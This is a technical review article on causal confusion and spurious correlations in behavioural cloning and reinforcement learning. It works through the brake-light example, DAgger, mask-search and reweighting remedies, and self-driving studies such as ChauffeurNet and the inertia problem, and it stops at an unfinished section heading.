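# Causal confusion and spurious correlations in reinforcement learning and behavioural cloning

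## Why a good predictor of actions can be a bad policy

Causal confusion, which some researchers call causal misidentification, is a fault in which a machine-learning system that chooses actions relies on something that merely accompanies the true cause of a correct action or a high reward. It occurs in robot arms, game players, agents built on language models and programs that imitate human drivers. It is easy to miss before deployment because systems with this fault tend to do well on the usual tests on recorded data.

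An agent's policy maps what it observes, such as a camera image or a written request, to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network, and two common ways to train it are behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning. In behavioural cloning, engineers record an expert's observations and actions, then train the network to predict each action from the observation. This is supervised learning, which is also used to train networks to label photographs. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward for its actions, and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more frequent. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the usual reason for preferring imitation, which is that people can often demonstrate a task, such as grasping an object, far more easily than they can write down a reward for it.

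Engineers first judge a cloned policy by its held-out error. They train it on part of the expert's recordings and count how often its predictions differ from the expert's actions in the rest. For a photo labeller, this error is good evidence of future performance, as long as new photos resemble the old ones. But a policy's actions help determine what it observes next, so once it takes over from the expert, it may meet situations that the recordings hardly contain. This gap between training and use is called distribution shift.

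### The brake light

The standard illustration is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, while the other has the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only the network without the dashboard drives properly on the road. The dashboard has an indicator that lights up when the driver brakes, and the network that sees it learns to brake when the light is on, mistaking an effect of braking for its cause. De Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in simple control tasks by adding the previous action to the input. They regard a policy that performs worse when given more information as a telltale sign of this failure.

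In an invented recording of 1,000 time steps, the driver stops for ten pedestrians, braking for ten steps each time. The brake light shows whether the driver braked at the previous step, so it comes on and goes off one step late.

| | Driver brakes | Driver does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 90 steps | 10 steps |
| Light off | 10 steps | 890 steps |

The rule "brake if the light is on" differs from the driver's action 20 times, once at the start of each stop and once just after its end, so it is 98% accurate on the recording. When the rule controls the car, the car sets off with the light off, so the rule does not brake, the light stays off, and the car passes all ten pedestrians without slowing. It behaves exactly as it would under the rule "never brake", which is 90% accurate on the recording. If something switched the light on, the car would brake and never release the brake.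 Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) collect several reports of this second behaviour from self-driving research in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, and call it latching.

An alternative rule ignores the light and brakes whenever a pedestrian detector fires. The detector is wrong at 3% of steps, so the rule makes about 30 errors on the recording: some 27 needless touches of the brake and three missed steps in the middle of stops. Its 97% accuracy is lower than that of the rule that never stops the car, so an engineer who chose by held-out error would pick the wrong one. On the road, the detector rule starts braking at the first step of a stop 97 times in 100, and it misses both of the first two steps only about once in 1,100 stops.

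With these numbers, a network with access to both signals would not combine them sensibly. The light is off and the detector fires at about 36 steps, and at roughly 27 of those the detector has raised a false alarm and the driver kept driving. Driving on is therefore the likelier action at such steps. The most accurate possible rule based on the two signals brakes only when the light is on *and* the detector fires. It makes about 13 errors in 1,000 steps, fewer than with either signal alone, but it too never begins to brake. Recording more hours with the same driver would not change these proportions.

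### Observing the light and setting it

A small diagram with three nodes shows what has gone wrong. The nodes are the situation a moment ago (a pedestrian ahead, the driver braking), the light now, and the driver's action now. An arrow runs from the earlier situation to the light, because the light displays the previous braking. Another runs from it to the present action, because a pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is usually still there. No arrow runs from the light to the action, because the driver ignores the light.

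The earlier situation is a confounder, a variable that makes two others correlate by influencing both. The correlation between light and braking is spurious because it exists in the data, but neither causes the other in the way the policy assumes. De Haan and colleagues call an input like the light a nuisance variable, to distinguish it from causes of the expert's action, such as the pedestrian. *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), describes a medical example in which a doctor gives expensive treatments to the sickest patients and cheap ones to the healthiest. Even if both treatments work equally well, the expensive one will correlate with worse outcomes, because the patients' health influenced both the prescription and the result.

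Two similar-looking probabilities differ here. The first, p(brake | light on), is how often braking occurs among the steps where the light happened to be on, which the table gives as 90 out of 100, or 0.9. The second, p(brake | do(light on)), is how often braking would occur if somebody switched the light on regardless of what the car had just been doing. Statisticians call this an intervention and write it with the do-operator. In the diagram, an intervention deletes every arrow pointing into the variable being set, because that variable no longer depends on its usual causes.

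With that arrow gone, the light carries no news about the earlier situation, and one has to average over how often each earlier situation occurs. The driver had been braking a moment before at 100 of the 1,000 steps, and went on braking at 90 of those. At the other 900 steps the driver began to brake ten times. So

p(brake | do(light on)) = 0.9 × 0.1 + (10/900) × 0.9 = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10.

Switching the light off by hand also gives 0.10, the driver's overall braking rate. The light predicts the driver's braking very well but has no influence on it.

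Much of machine learning can ignore the difference. Supervised learning normally assumes that the data in use come from the same distribution as the training data, and under that assumption a nuisance variable remains as predictive as it was in training. A classifier that recognises cows partly by the alpine pasture behind them works well until it is shown a cow on a beach. Kaddour and colleagues even call the reliance on the pasture an advantage, since discarding a working predictor would be wasteful if the distribution never changed.

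An agent breaks the assumption by acting. While the human drove, the light reflected the human's decisions, which depended on the road, but once the policy drives, the light reflects the policy's own decisions. In effect, the policy has intervened on its own input. De Haan and colleagues therefore treat any shift in the observations as an intervention on them, and conclude that a policy will be robust if it gets p(action | do(observation)) right. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner can match the expert under all such interventions only if it has identified which inputs cause the expert's actions.

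Spencer and colleagues dispute this diagnosis. They point out that every variable in de Haan and colleagues' experiments is observable, including the earlier state and action. With unlimited data covering every situation and a policy class rich enough to contain the expert's policy, plain cloning would recover the expert's behaviour without causal reasoning. They attribute the failure to distribution shift made worse by feedback from the policy's actions to its inputs.

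The braking example partly supports their argument. With a perfect pedestrian detector, the pedestrian rule would make no errors on the recording, so cloning would prefer it to the light rule. Cloning prefers the light rule only because the detector is imperfect. Spencer and colleagues would then ask how much more often the learner meets a situation than the expert did. The combination "pedestrian ahead, light off" occurs in ten steps of the recording and in 100 steps when the car follows the light rule past the same ten pedestrians, a ratio of ten. Their theorem bounds the extra mistakes over the whole drive by the number of steps times this ratio times the error rate on the recording, which is 1,000 × 10 × 0.02 = 200, and the light rule makes 100.

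The disagreement matters mostly for choosing a remedy. De Haan and colleagues look for the inputs that cause the action and discard the others, whereas Spencer and colleagues keep the inputs and use a simulator to correct for the shift. Both groups agree that if something the expert acted on is truly hidden from the learner, even infinite data will not fix plain cloning. Real sensors are closer to the 3% detector than to the perfect one, so the causal description helps identify which input to distrust, even where the statistical objection is correct.

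### Asking the expert again

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the best-known remedy for distribution shift. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε on the situations the expert visits, the paper shows that it can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it acts for itself over T steps, rather than the Tε one might expect. The paper cites a sequence-prediction example in which each output becomes the next input. At an error rate of 1%, the formula for that example gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, because a wrong output makes the following ones wrong too.

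Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), gets the missing data by letting the learner make its mistakes in front of the expert:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let the current policy act, and note every situation it gets into. (In early rounds the expert may take some of the turns, so that a poor policy does not waste the session.)
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
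4. Add these labelled situations to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

In the braking example, one round is enough. The light rule drives 1,000 steps past ten pedestrians with the light off throughout, and the expert labels 100 of those steps "brake". In the combined 2,000 steps, the light rule is now wrong 120 times, or 6% of the time, while the detector rule is still wrong 3% of the time. When the light is off and the detector fires, the right answer is now "brake" about two times in three, so the most accurate rule based on these signals is now to follow the detector alone. Nobody had to tell the learner that the light was a nuisance variable, because the new data contain enough cases in which the old correlation fails.

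Ross and colleagues saw the same thing in two video games. In a racing game on a track that floats in space, a policy cloned from a human player kept falling off. More demonstration laps did not help because they were nearly all alike and seldom showed a recovery. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because it had no examples of that position. With DAgger, Mario got stuck in the early rounds, the expert labelled those positions with the right actions, and the policy learned to get free.

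The theory behind DAgger replaces T²ε with uTε, where u measures how much worse a single wrong action can make the outcome if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The improvement is large when mistakes are recoverable and disappears when a single mistake is fatal. Foster and colleagues later showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for neural networks, can also achieve an error that grows only linearly with the length of the task. Their result holds if the expert is deterministic, the same policy serves at every step, and the learner's class of policies includes the expert's. They also prove that interacting with the expert brings no general improvement in that setting. The imperfect detector violates the condition that the learner's class includes the expert's policy, and Foster and colleagues think that the instabilities of cloning probably do arise in practice,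 for reasons that existing theory is too coarse to capture.

DAgger's drawback is that an expert has to say, moment by moment, what the right action would have been, such as the right steering angle for a car that someone else is steering. Spencer and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings, and with a human driver, creating the situations to be labelled may also be dangerous. The objection is much weaker when the expert is a program. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used a larger language model to teach small ones to repair software. Each session mixed teacher and student turns, and the teacher labelled every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, the students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best competing training method in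 the comparison.

### Where spurious correlations come from

The brake light is one of several misleading inputs that reveal the agent's own past actions. Driving, walking and most games change slowly, so the last action predicts the next one well. Any input that reveals the last action, such as speed, motion blur or a stack of recent frames, therefore offers a shortcut, which is a rule that is easier to learn than the intended one and performs as well on the recordings. DAgger suits these cases because the correlation breaks as soon as the learner acts.

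Other correlations come from how people collected the data. Suppose one laboratory films its robot from the left while it picks up cups, and another films from the right while its robot opens drawers. Within each laboratory's data, the camera position provides no information about the task. In the pooled data it identifies the task completely, so a policy can learn to rely on the camera position and ignore the instruction. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that shortcut learning can arise when task-relevant and task-irrelevant factors are statistically dependent in the training data, even though they are independent in the world. Testing the policy in either laboratory with the usual task and camera position would not expose the fault. A test that could expose it would move the camera, or ask the robot to open a drawer in the laboratory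 where it has only picked up cups.

A third source is information that only the expert had, such as a driver's view of a junction outside the camera's frame. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that an imitator without this information can treat its own guess as evidence about what it could not see. Masking the dashboard does not help here, because the problem is a missing input.

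## Control benchmarks with the previous action added to the input

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the brake-light failure in five standard tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the imitator's input. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling. The other three are Atari video games: Pong, the racing game Enduro, and UpNDown, in which a car drives over hilly roads. For experts, they trained programs by reinforcement learning and used recordings of their play as demonstrations.

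Each task had two versions. In the "confounded" version, the observation included the previous action, as an extra number in the state vector for MountainCar and Hopper and as a small digit on the screen for the games. The learner had no information about which number or part of the screen this was. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens were unchanged. Both versions used the same network architecture and demonstrations, so they differed only in access to the previous action.

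All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When run in the environment, the original policies approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower validation loss than the original policy but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues present the artificial on-screen digit as a stand-in for the memory and motion cues that real systems have. The original Atari input already consists of two successive frames, which reveal some recent movement, so the experiment compares a faint trace of the previous action with an explicit one. Adding the explicit one was enough to make the policy perform worse.

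### Why the recordings do not identify the causes

Causal discovery algorithms try to identify the nuisance variable by analysing the demonstrations. The PC algorithm, which is widely used, tests which correlations disappear once other variables are known. Here it would test whether an input still carries information about the expert's action when the previous state and previous action are known, and would count the input as a cause if it does.

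De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar. On their own, the two true causes (the car's position and velocity) carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027. Taken at face value, these results mean that none of the three variables is a cause, and that the nuisance variable comes closest to being one.

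The test fails because MountainCar's physics is deterministic. The previous position, velocity and action determine the present position and velocity exactly, so the present values add no further information. The PC algorithm assumes faithfulness, which means variables are independent only where the causal diagram implies it. Deterministic physics violates that assumption, as does anything constant in the observation, such as the frame of the windshield or a fixed goal. De Haan and colleagues concluded that the learner has to intervene.

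### One network for every mask

The method first prepares a policy for every possible set of inputs that cause the expert's action. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ such sets. A mask G, a list of n zeros and ones, represents each set. Confounded MountainCar has three inputs and so eight masks, while Hopper has 14 inputs and 16,384 masks.

Training a separate network for each mask would soon become impossible, so a single network f covers them all. At every training step, the program draws a random mask, sets the hidden inputs to zero, and trains the network to predict the expert's action from what remains. The network also receives the mask itself, which allows it to distinguish a hidden input from one whose value happens to be zero. In symbols, training minimises

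E_G [ ℓ( f([X ⊙ G, G]), A ) ],

where X is the observation, A the expert's action, X ⊙ G the observation with the hidden inputs set to zero, and E_G the average over masks drawn uniformly at random. The loss ℓ is the squared error for continuous actions and the cross-entropy for discrete ones. After training, fixing a mask turns the network into the policy that relies on those inputs only.

The remaining task is to find the right mask, which de Haan and colleagues call targeted intervention. If rewards are available, the search runs as follows:

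1. Treat all masks as equally likely.
2. Draw a mask, let its policy act for one episode, and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the total reward from the mask, using all episodes so far.
4. Make masks with a higher predicted reward more likely, and go back to step 2. After a set number of episodes, return the likeliest mask.

The linear model gives each input i a weight wᵢ and scores a mask by adding the weights of its visible inputs to a constant b, so E(G) = ⟨w, G⟩ + b. The search therefore has to estimate only n weights and the constant, even though there are 2ⁿ masks. It draws masks with probability proportional to exp⟨w, G⟩.

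The braking example has two inputs, the light and the pedestrian detector, so there are four masks. Suppose the car scores a point for each of the ten pedestrians it brakes for. With only the detector visible, it scores about ten points. With only the light, both inputs or neither, it scores none because it never begins to brake. Masks that include the detector average five points and those without it average zero, so the detector's weight is +5. Likewise, the light's weight is −5. The search would then choose "detector only" about 99 times in 100. A linear score can miss the best mask when the value of one input depends on which others are visible. Here the detector is useless while the light is visible, but the linear score still finds the best mask.

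The other search uses labels from the expert. The learner acts under randomly chosen masks and collects the states it meets. For each state, the program measures how far the separate masked policies diverge from their average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The expert labels only the states with the greatest disagreement. The program then scores masks by how well their policies predict these labels, and fits the linear weights to the scores. For example, a label helps to separate the masks when the detector fires and the light is off, because the braking policies disagree there, but not on an empty road with the light off, where they all agree.

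### How well the search worked

On MountainCar and Hopper, the reward-based search closed most of the gap between the confounded and original policies within tens of episodes. De Haan and colleagues found that the resulting masks kept the true causes and hid the previous action. For comparison, they ran GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), in which a policy acts in the environment and learns to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the expert's. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper.

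An Atari frame is not a list of separate inputs, so a separate network first compressed each frame into 30 numbers (50 for UpNDown). Even 30 numbers allow about a billion masks. The search improved the confounded policies in all three games, and on Pong and UpNDown they matched policies trained without the digit. Those reference policies used the same compressed frames, which reduced their performance somewhat. GAIL did no better than chance in any of the games. A simpler alternative is to train with random masks and then give the network all the inputs. This improved results on MountainCar, Hopper and UpNDown, but not on Pong or Enduro.

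Querying the expert also identified the correct masks on MountainCar and Hopper. It led to lower final rewards than the reward-based search, but used far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. It did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward, because a policy can agree with the expert almost everywhere and still lose the point by choosing the wrong action at a few critical moments.

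The method also requires each input to represent a single variable. De Haan and colleagues tested this by multiplying MountainCar's three inputs by a random rotation matrix, so that each new input mixed position, velocity and previous action. The inputs still contained the same information, but no mask could hide only the previous action. Rewards in this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

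| Search | Separate inputs | Mixed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Running policies for reward (30 episodes) | −137 | −145 |
| Asking the expert (20 queries) | −140 | −165 |

De Haan and colleagues report no measure of spread for these figures. The drop of 25 under expert queries is more convincing than the drop of 8 under policy execution.

### What the theorem requires

In an appendix, De Haan and colleagues prove a theorem about interventions for diagrams in which the previous state and action influence every input, and some of the inputs influence the expert's present action. If the learner's model has a diagram of this type, both models are faithful, and the learner's p(action | do(inputs)) equals the expert's for every setting of the inputs, then the learner's diagram has the same arrows as the expert's.

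The proof uses the fact that once an intervention has cut the arrows into the inputs, an input can correlate with the action only if an arrow runs from it to the action. Two models with the same interventional probabilities agree on which inputs correlate with the action, and therefore on which inputs have arrows to it. Faithfulness is less of a problem here than for the PC algorithm, because the past no longer determines the inputs once somebody sets them.

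The demanding condition in the theorem is "every setting of the inputs". A policy that drives a car encounters only the situations its own driving produces, and it could handle all of those while being wrong about combinations of inputs that never arise. The theorem therefore shows that the right graph is necessary for complete robustness, but a policy can do its job without being completely robust.

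### The objection from distribution shift

Spencer and colleagues blame distribution shift for these failures, and part of their argument rests on the formal definition of confounding. An input and an action are confounded only if p(action | do(input)) differs from p(action | input). The two probabilities differ when the input is the brake light alone, but they are the same when the input also includes the pedestrian, because the driver responds only to the pedestrian. Spencer and colleagues found no confounder by this definition in de Haan and colleagues' tasks.

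The paper's remedy is ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), which uses the existing recordings and a simulator. In its simplest version, ALICE runs the current policy in the simulator and estimates how many times as often the policy encounters each situation as the expert did. It then multiplies the training error in each situation by this ratio. In the braking example, the ratio for "pedestrian ahead, light off" is ten, so each of the ten recorded steps of this kind counts tenfold. Steps with the light on get zero weight, because the light never comes on under the light rule. The light rule's weighted error rises from 2% to 10% while the detector rule's stays at 3%, so retraining selects the detector rule without new labels from the expert.

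The correction only reweights recorded steps, so it could not help if the recording contained no step with a pedestrian ahead and the light off. Spencer and colleagues accept that the learner needs an interactive expert, as in DAgger, when the policy class excludes the expert's policy and the expert never visits some of the states the learner reaches.

They also reran plain behavioural cloning on common benchmarks with 25 expert demonstrations, with and without the previous action in the input. Higher rewards are better in every row.

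| Task | Expert | Cloning without previous action | Cloning with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 ± 14.2 | −80.0 ± 18.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 ± 2.4 | −4.5 ± 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 ± 495 | 4,338 ± 792 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 ± 634 | 4,451 ± 1,491 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 ± 1,801 | 2,919 ± 1,968 |

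Spencer and colleagues found that adding the previous action to the input did no harm on MountainCar, contrary to de Haan and colleagues' result. They attribute the difference to their stronger optimisation and different networks, and consider these benchmarks too easy to reproduce the failures that engineers see in real systems. De Haan and colleagues' GAIL experiment also supports Spencer and colleagues. GAIL does not look for causes, but it learned about equally well on Hopper with and without the previous action because it trains on situations that its own behaviour creates.

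The table is weaker evidence on the other tasks. Adding the previous action lowered the average reward in four of the seven, including by 17% on Walker2d and 13% on Ant, although the spreads overlap widely. The table omits Hopper and all Atari games, so it provides no evidence against the Pong result. These experiments also don't test ALICE, because plain cloning did so well that it left almost nothing to correct.

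More data would not easily settle the dispute either. Some of de Haan and colleagues' confounded policies caught up when trained on many more demonstrations, as Spencer and colleagues would predict. Others did not catch up within the range tested. The range may have been too small, or the expert's demonstrations may have lacked the situations needed to distinguish causes from nuisance variables. An expert that plays well may never produce those situations, however long it plays.

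The choice of method depends on what an engineer has available. ALICE needs a simulator and an expert who has visited, at least occasionally, every situation the learner will reach. De Haan and colleagues' reward-based search doesn't need that coverage, but it needs a reward and has to run bad policies, which would be unacceptable on a real car.

Later work still uses the term causal confusion, but often more narrowly. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses it for spurious correlations with features that the learner can observe and treats hidden variables separately, which fits Spencer and colleagues' distinction. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) discusses the open question of whether robustness methods without a causal model could replace causal adjustment.

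### Choosing the starting state

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither rewards nor further queries to the expert. It relies on engineers often being able to choose the state in which a demonstration begins. For example, they can start a simulated pole at a random angle and let the expert take over, although they cannot easily set the brake light in the middle of a drive.

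Random starting states help because the first step of an episode has no history, whereas later almost all variables correlate with each other through their shared past. There is no previous action to display at the first step, so Pfrommer and colleagues let the indicator show a random one. The indicator is then independent of the pole's angle, while any input that depicts the pole still depends on that angle.

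For each input, the algorithm looks for a state variable, such as the angle, whose starting value is related, across all the demonstrations, to both the input at the first step and at least one of the expert's first few actions. If it finds none, it hides the input throughout training. It measures these relationships with Hoeffding's D, a statistic that can detect relationships of any shape.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, given unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm will almost surely not hide an input that the expert uses. The proof assumes that the causal diagram stays the same over time, that the expert reacts to an input within a known number of steps, that the expert relies only on inputs that reflect the underlying state, and that the probabilities meet a technical smoothness condition. The algorithm is not guaranteed to hide every nuisance variable. Choosing the starting state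 at random never makes it miss a nuisance variable it would otherwise have found, and in some systems lets it find one that correlations would otherwise have concealed.

The experiments used two simulated systems with camera images. In CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, a square in the corner changed from green to red according to the last force applied. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, and a red dot in the corner showed the last two joint torques. With 1,000 expert demonstrations for CartPole and 2,000 for Reacher, the masked policies clearly outperformed plain cloning. On CartPole, the masked policy performed almost as well as one trained with the corner covered by hand. The gap was larger on Reacher, probably because the image-compressing network had not fully separated the dot from the rest of the scene.

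The method requires the engineer to measure the true starting state and record the expert from random starts, so an existing archive of ordinary demonstrations is not enough. It also works best on indicators that are not part of the physical state. A car's speed reveals how the driver has been using the pedals, but it is also a state variable that influences what a good driver does next. Speed would meet both conditions and stay visible, even if the policy went on to misuse it.

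### Causal-ACT and the missing cubes

In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the mask search to a much larger policy. They started from ACT, the Action Chunking Transformer, which takes a camera image and the robot's joint positions and predicts the next 100 movements at once. Their version, Causal-ACT, masks the features that an image network extracts from the camera image, then searches for a good mask by running the policy and measuring its reward.

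In the simulated task, one arm of a two-armed robot has to pick up a red cube and hand it to the other arm. During training, six other cubes always lay on the table in the same places. Chen and colleagues removed them for the test. The nuisance variable is therefore a fixed background that is unrelated to the previous action.

ACT completed 89% of transfers with the six cubes present and 23% without them. It still touched the red cube in 87% of those episodes without the six cubes, so most of the failures came after the arm had reached it. Causal-ACT completed 96% with the cubes and 82% without. (The paper's text gives 88% for the latter, but both of its results tables give 82%.) These are averages over three training runs with 50 test episodes each.

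Chen and colleagues also compared Causal-ACT with domain randomisation, which varies the irrelevant parts of the scene during training. They trained ACT on demonstrations with one to six extra cubes of varying colour and position. When each number of cubes was equally likely, ACT completed 91% of the test transfers, more than Causal-ACT. When there were always six, it completed 34%. Randomisation therefore worked best here, provided that some training scenes resembled the test scene. It also required new demonstrations, whereas Causal-ACT used the original ones and about ten more minutes of training, followed by 50 search episodes.

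The search probably did not find the causes of the expert's actions. The linear model has a weight for each of the image network's 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 features, and fifty episode rewards cannot determine that many weights. A randomly chosen mask already raised the success rate from 23% to 48%, so part of the gain came from training with random masks. The search added the remaining 34 percentage points, but may have done so by finding a mask that happened to work well. Chen and colleagues name the size of the search space as a limitation. They do not specify whether the six cubes were on the table during the search episodes. If the cubes were present, a policy that relied on them could have earned as much reward as one that ignored them.

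With nothing masked, Causal-ACT succeeded in only 2% of episodes. Random masks of this size nearly always hide close to half of the features, so the network had almost never seen them all during training. The failure probably stems more from this lack of training than from any harm done by the extra information, as Chen and colleagues partly suggest.

They also argue that the inputs don't have to represent separate things, a condition de Haan and colleagues had required. Their proof shows that the function from the true causes to the action is well defined as long as the action does not cause itself. The proof is correct, but it does not solve the problem of the rotated MountainCar inputs, where every mixed number contains some of the position and velocity that the expert uses. Every number therefore counts as a cause, so the correct mask keeps them all, and the previous action stays in the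 input.

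## Self-driving cars that imitate their own past motion

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to their benchmarks by hand. In a car, the cameras and speedometer already reveal the previous action. Engineers who trained models to imitate human drivers worried about this well before it was called causal confusion.

### Leaving the history out, or hiding half of it

LeCun, Muller and colleagues, in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, trained a network to steer a 50-centimetre robot truck using only the current pair of images from its two cameras, although several frames in a row would have made nearby obstacles easier to pick out. A person drove the truck by remote control through parks, gardens and building sites in the winter of 2003–04, and the network learned to predict the steering angle from 95,000 pairs of images.

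LeCun and colleagues reasoned that because people steer smoothly, the current rate of turn predicts the next steering angle very well. A network given several frames could work out the rate of turn and repeat it, and the robot "would simply turn in circles". They report no test of this prediction.

A self-driving car can't easily do without history, because a single frame doesn't show how fast other vehicles are moving. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) kept the car's past motion in the input but hid it part of the time. Their planner, built at the self-driving-car company Waymo, receives top-down drawings of the road, the traffic lights, the other vehicles, the intended route and a trail of dots marking the car's own positions over the previous eight seconds. It was trained on about 60 days of continuous driving.

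Bansal and colleagues illustrate the danger with a stop sign. In the recordings, the expert's past motion shows the car slowing as it nears the sign, so a network can learn to stop only when the past motion already shows slowing. When the network drives, it never starts to slow the car, so the car never stops.

Bansal and colleagues therefore deleted the whole trail except the current position in half of the training examples. In those examples, the network can predict the stop only from the rest of the scene. In the other half, extrapolating the trail still lowers the training error, and a flexible network could in principle learn a separate rule for each case. In simulation, all the versions they trained handled simple scenes with stop signs, and the final version also behaved correctly when they removed the sign. But they trained every version with these deletions, so the experiments can't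 show how much the deletions contributed. In the nearest test, de Haan and colleagues found that training with random masks helped in three of their five control tasks.

### A lower loss and more collisions

*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) directly compares policies with and without history in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which has realistic city traffic. The system detects vehicles and pedestrians in the front camera's image and draws them on an overhead plan. The network receives the image and the plan and chooses among nine combinations of steering and speed. In some versions, the plan also shows the car's own recent path.

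The game's navigation system was the expert and supplied 2.5 million frames along 1,000 routes. The tests consisted of ten runs at each of eight locations not used in training. Whenever the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game took over, which counted as an intervention.

| Orientation of the plan | Own path shown | Held-out loss | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
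|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

The paper calls the held-out loss "perplexity", although it is a cross-entropy; lower is better. With the car's own path in the input, the loss fell by 16% in one orientation and 12% in the other, while the distance between interventions fell by 46% and 59%. The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size, because the spreads are wide and the distances don't match the intervention rates if both are in metres. The mismatch may come from how the paper averages over runs.

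Wang and colleagues also disturbed the expert's driving every 30 seconds to record how it recovered, an idea taken from DAgger. Adding history still made the policy worse, so a modest number of recovery examples wasn't enough to prevent this. Adding a road map to the plan also shortened the distances, but it slightly raised the held-out loss, so an engineer would have had some warning.

Wang and colleagues say behavioural cloning overfits to the expert's data, while de Haan and colleagues reprint part of the table as evidence of causal confusion. The results fit either explanation, but they rule out ordinary overfitting to the training examples, which would have raised the held-out loss.

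### The inertia problem

Speed is harder to deal with than a trail of past positions, because a policy that doesn't know its speed can't tell whether to accelerate or brake to reach the right speed. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, identified a failure that the speed input causes and named it the inertia problem.

Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light. A recording with ten steps per second has 300 steps of the stationary car, and the driver presses the throttle in perhaps the last two. The rule "if the speed is zero, stay put" is more than 99% accurate during the wait. A policy that follows this rule can stop when it should but then never start moving again.

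Codevilla and colleagues studied the problem in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. An automated expert with full access to the simulator's state drove for 100 hours in one town, in four kinds of weather. The policies received a camera image, the current speed and a command such as "turn left at the next junction". In the NoCrash test, a policy had to reach a destination within a time limit and without a significant collision. The test had 25 routes for each level of traffic, and the harder conditions used a second town and new weather.

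Their remedy is to train the network that processes the camera image to also predict the car's current speed from that image. A single frame doesn't show motion, so the network has to use visible cues associated with particular speeds, such as a red light, a bend or a clear road. The part that controls the car uses the same image features, which makes it less dependent on the speed input. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes for policies trained on ten hours of driving.

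| Traffic | Training town and weather: without speed prediction | With | New town and weather: without speed prediction | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 ± 1 | 97 ± 2 | 66 ± 2 | 90 ± 2 |
| Regular | 72 ± 5 | 83 ± 0 | 54 ± 2 | 56 ± 2 |
| Dense | 28 ± 1 | 42 ± 2 | 13 ± 4 | 24 ± 8 |

Both collisions and stalled cars lower the success rate, so the gains may not all come from reducing inertia. Codevilla and colleagues still found stalled cars after adding the speed prediction, and they don't regard it as a final solution.

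Training on more data sometimes worsened performance. In the new town and weather, without traffic, the policy with speed prediction ran out of time in 4% of episodes after training on ten hours of data and in 42% after training on 100. Its success rate fell from 91% to 55%. Codevilla and colleagues separately counted episodes in which the car stood still without throttle for at least eight seconds before the timeout, and found that these also became more common with more data. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the additional hours, which mostly repeated common situations.

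The effect wasn't universal, since timeouts in the new town with familiar weather fell from 13% to 8% with the larger dataset. Results also varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

Bansal and colleagues had removed long stationary stretches from their recordings, which weakens the correlation in the training data. Their planner still occasionally got stuck when passing obstacles at low speed.

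### What a planner can score without cameras

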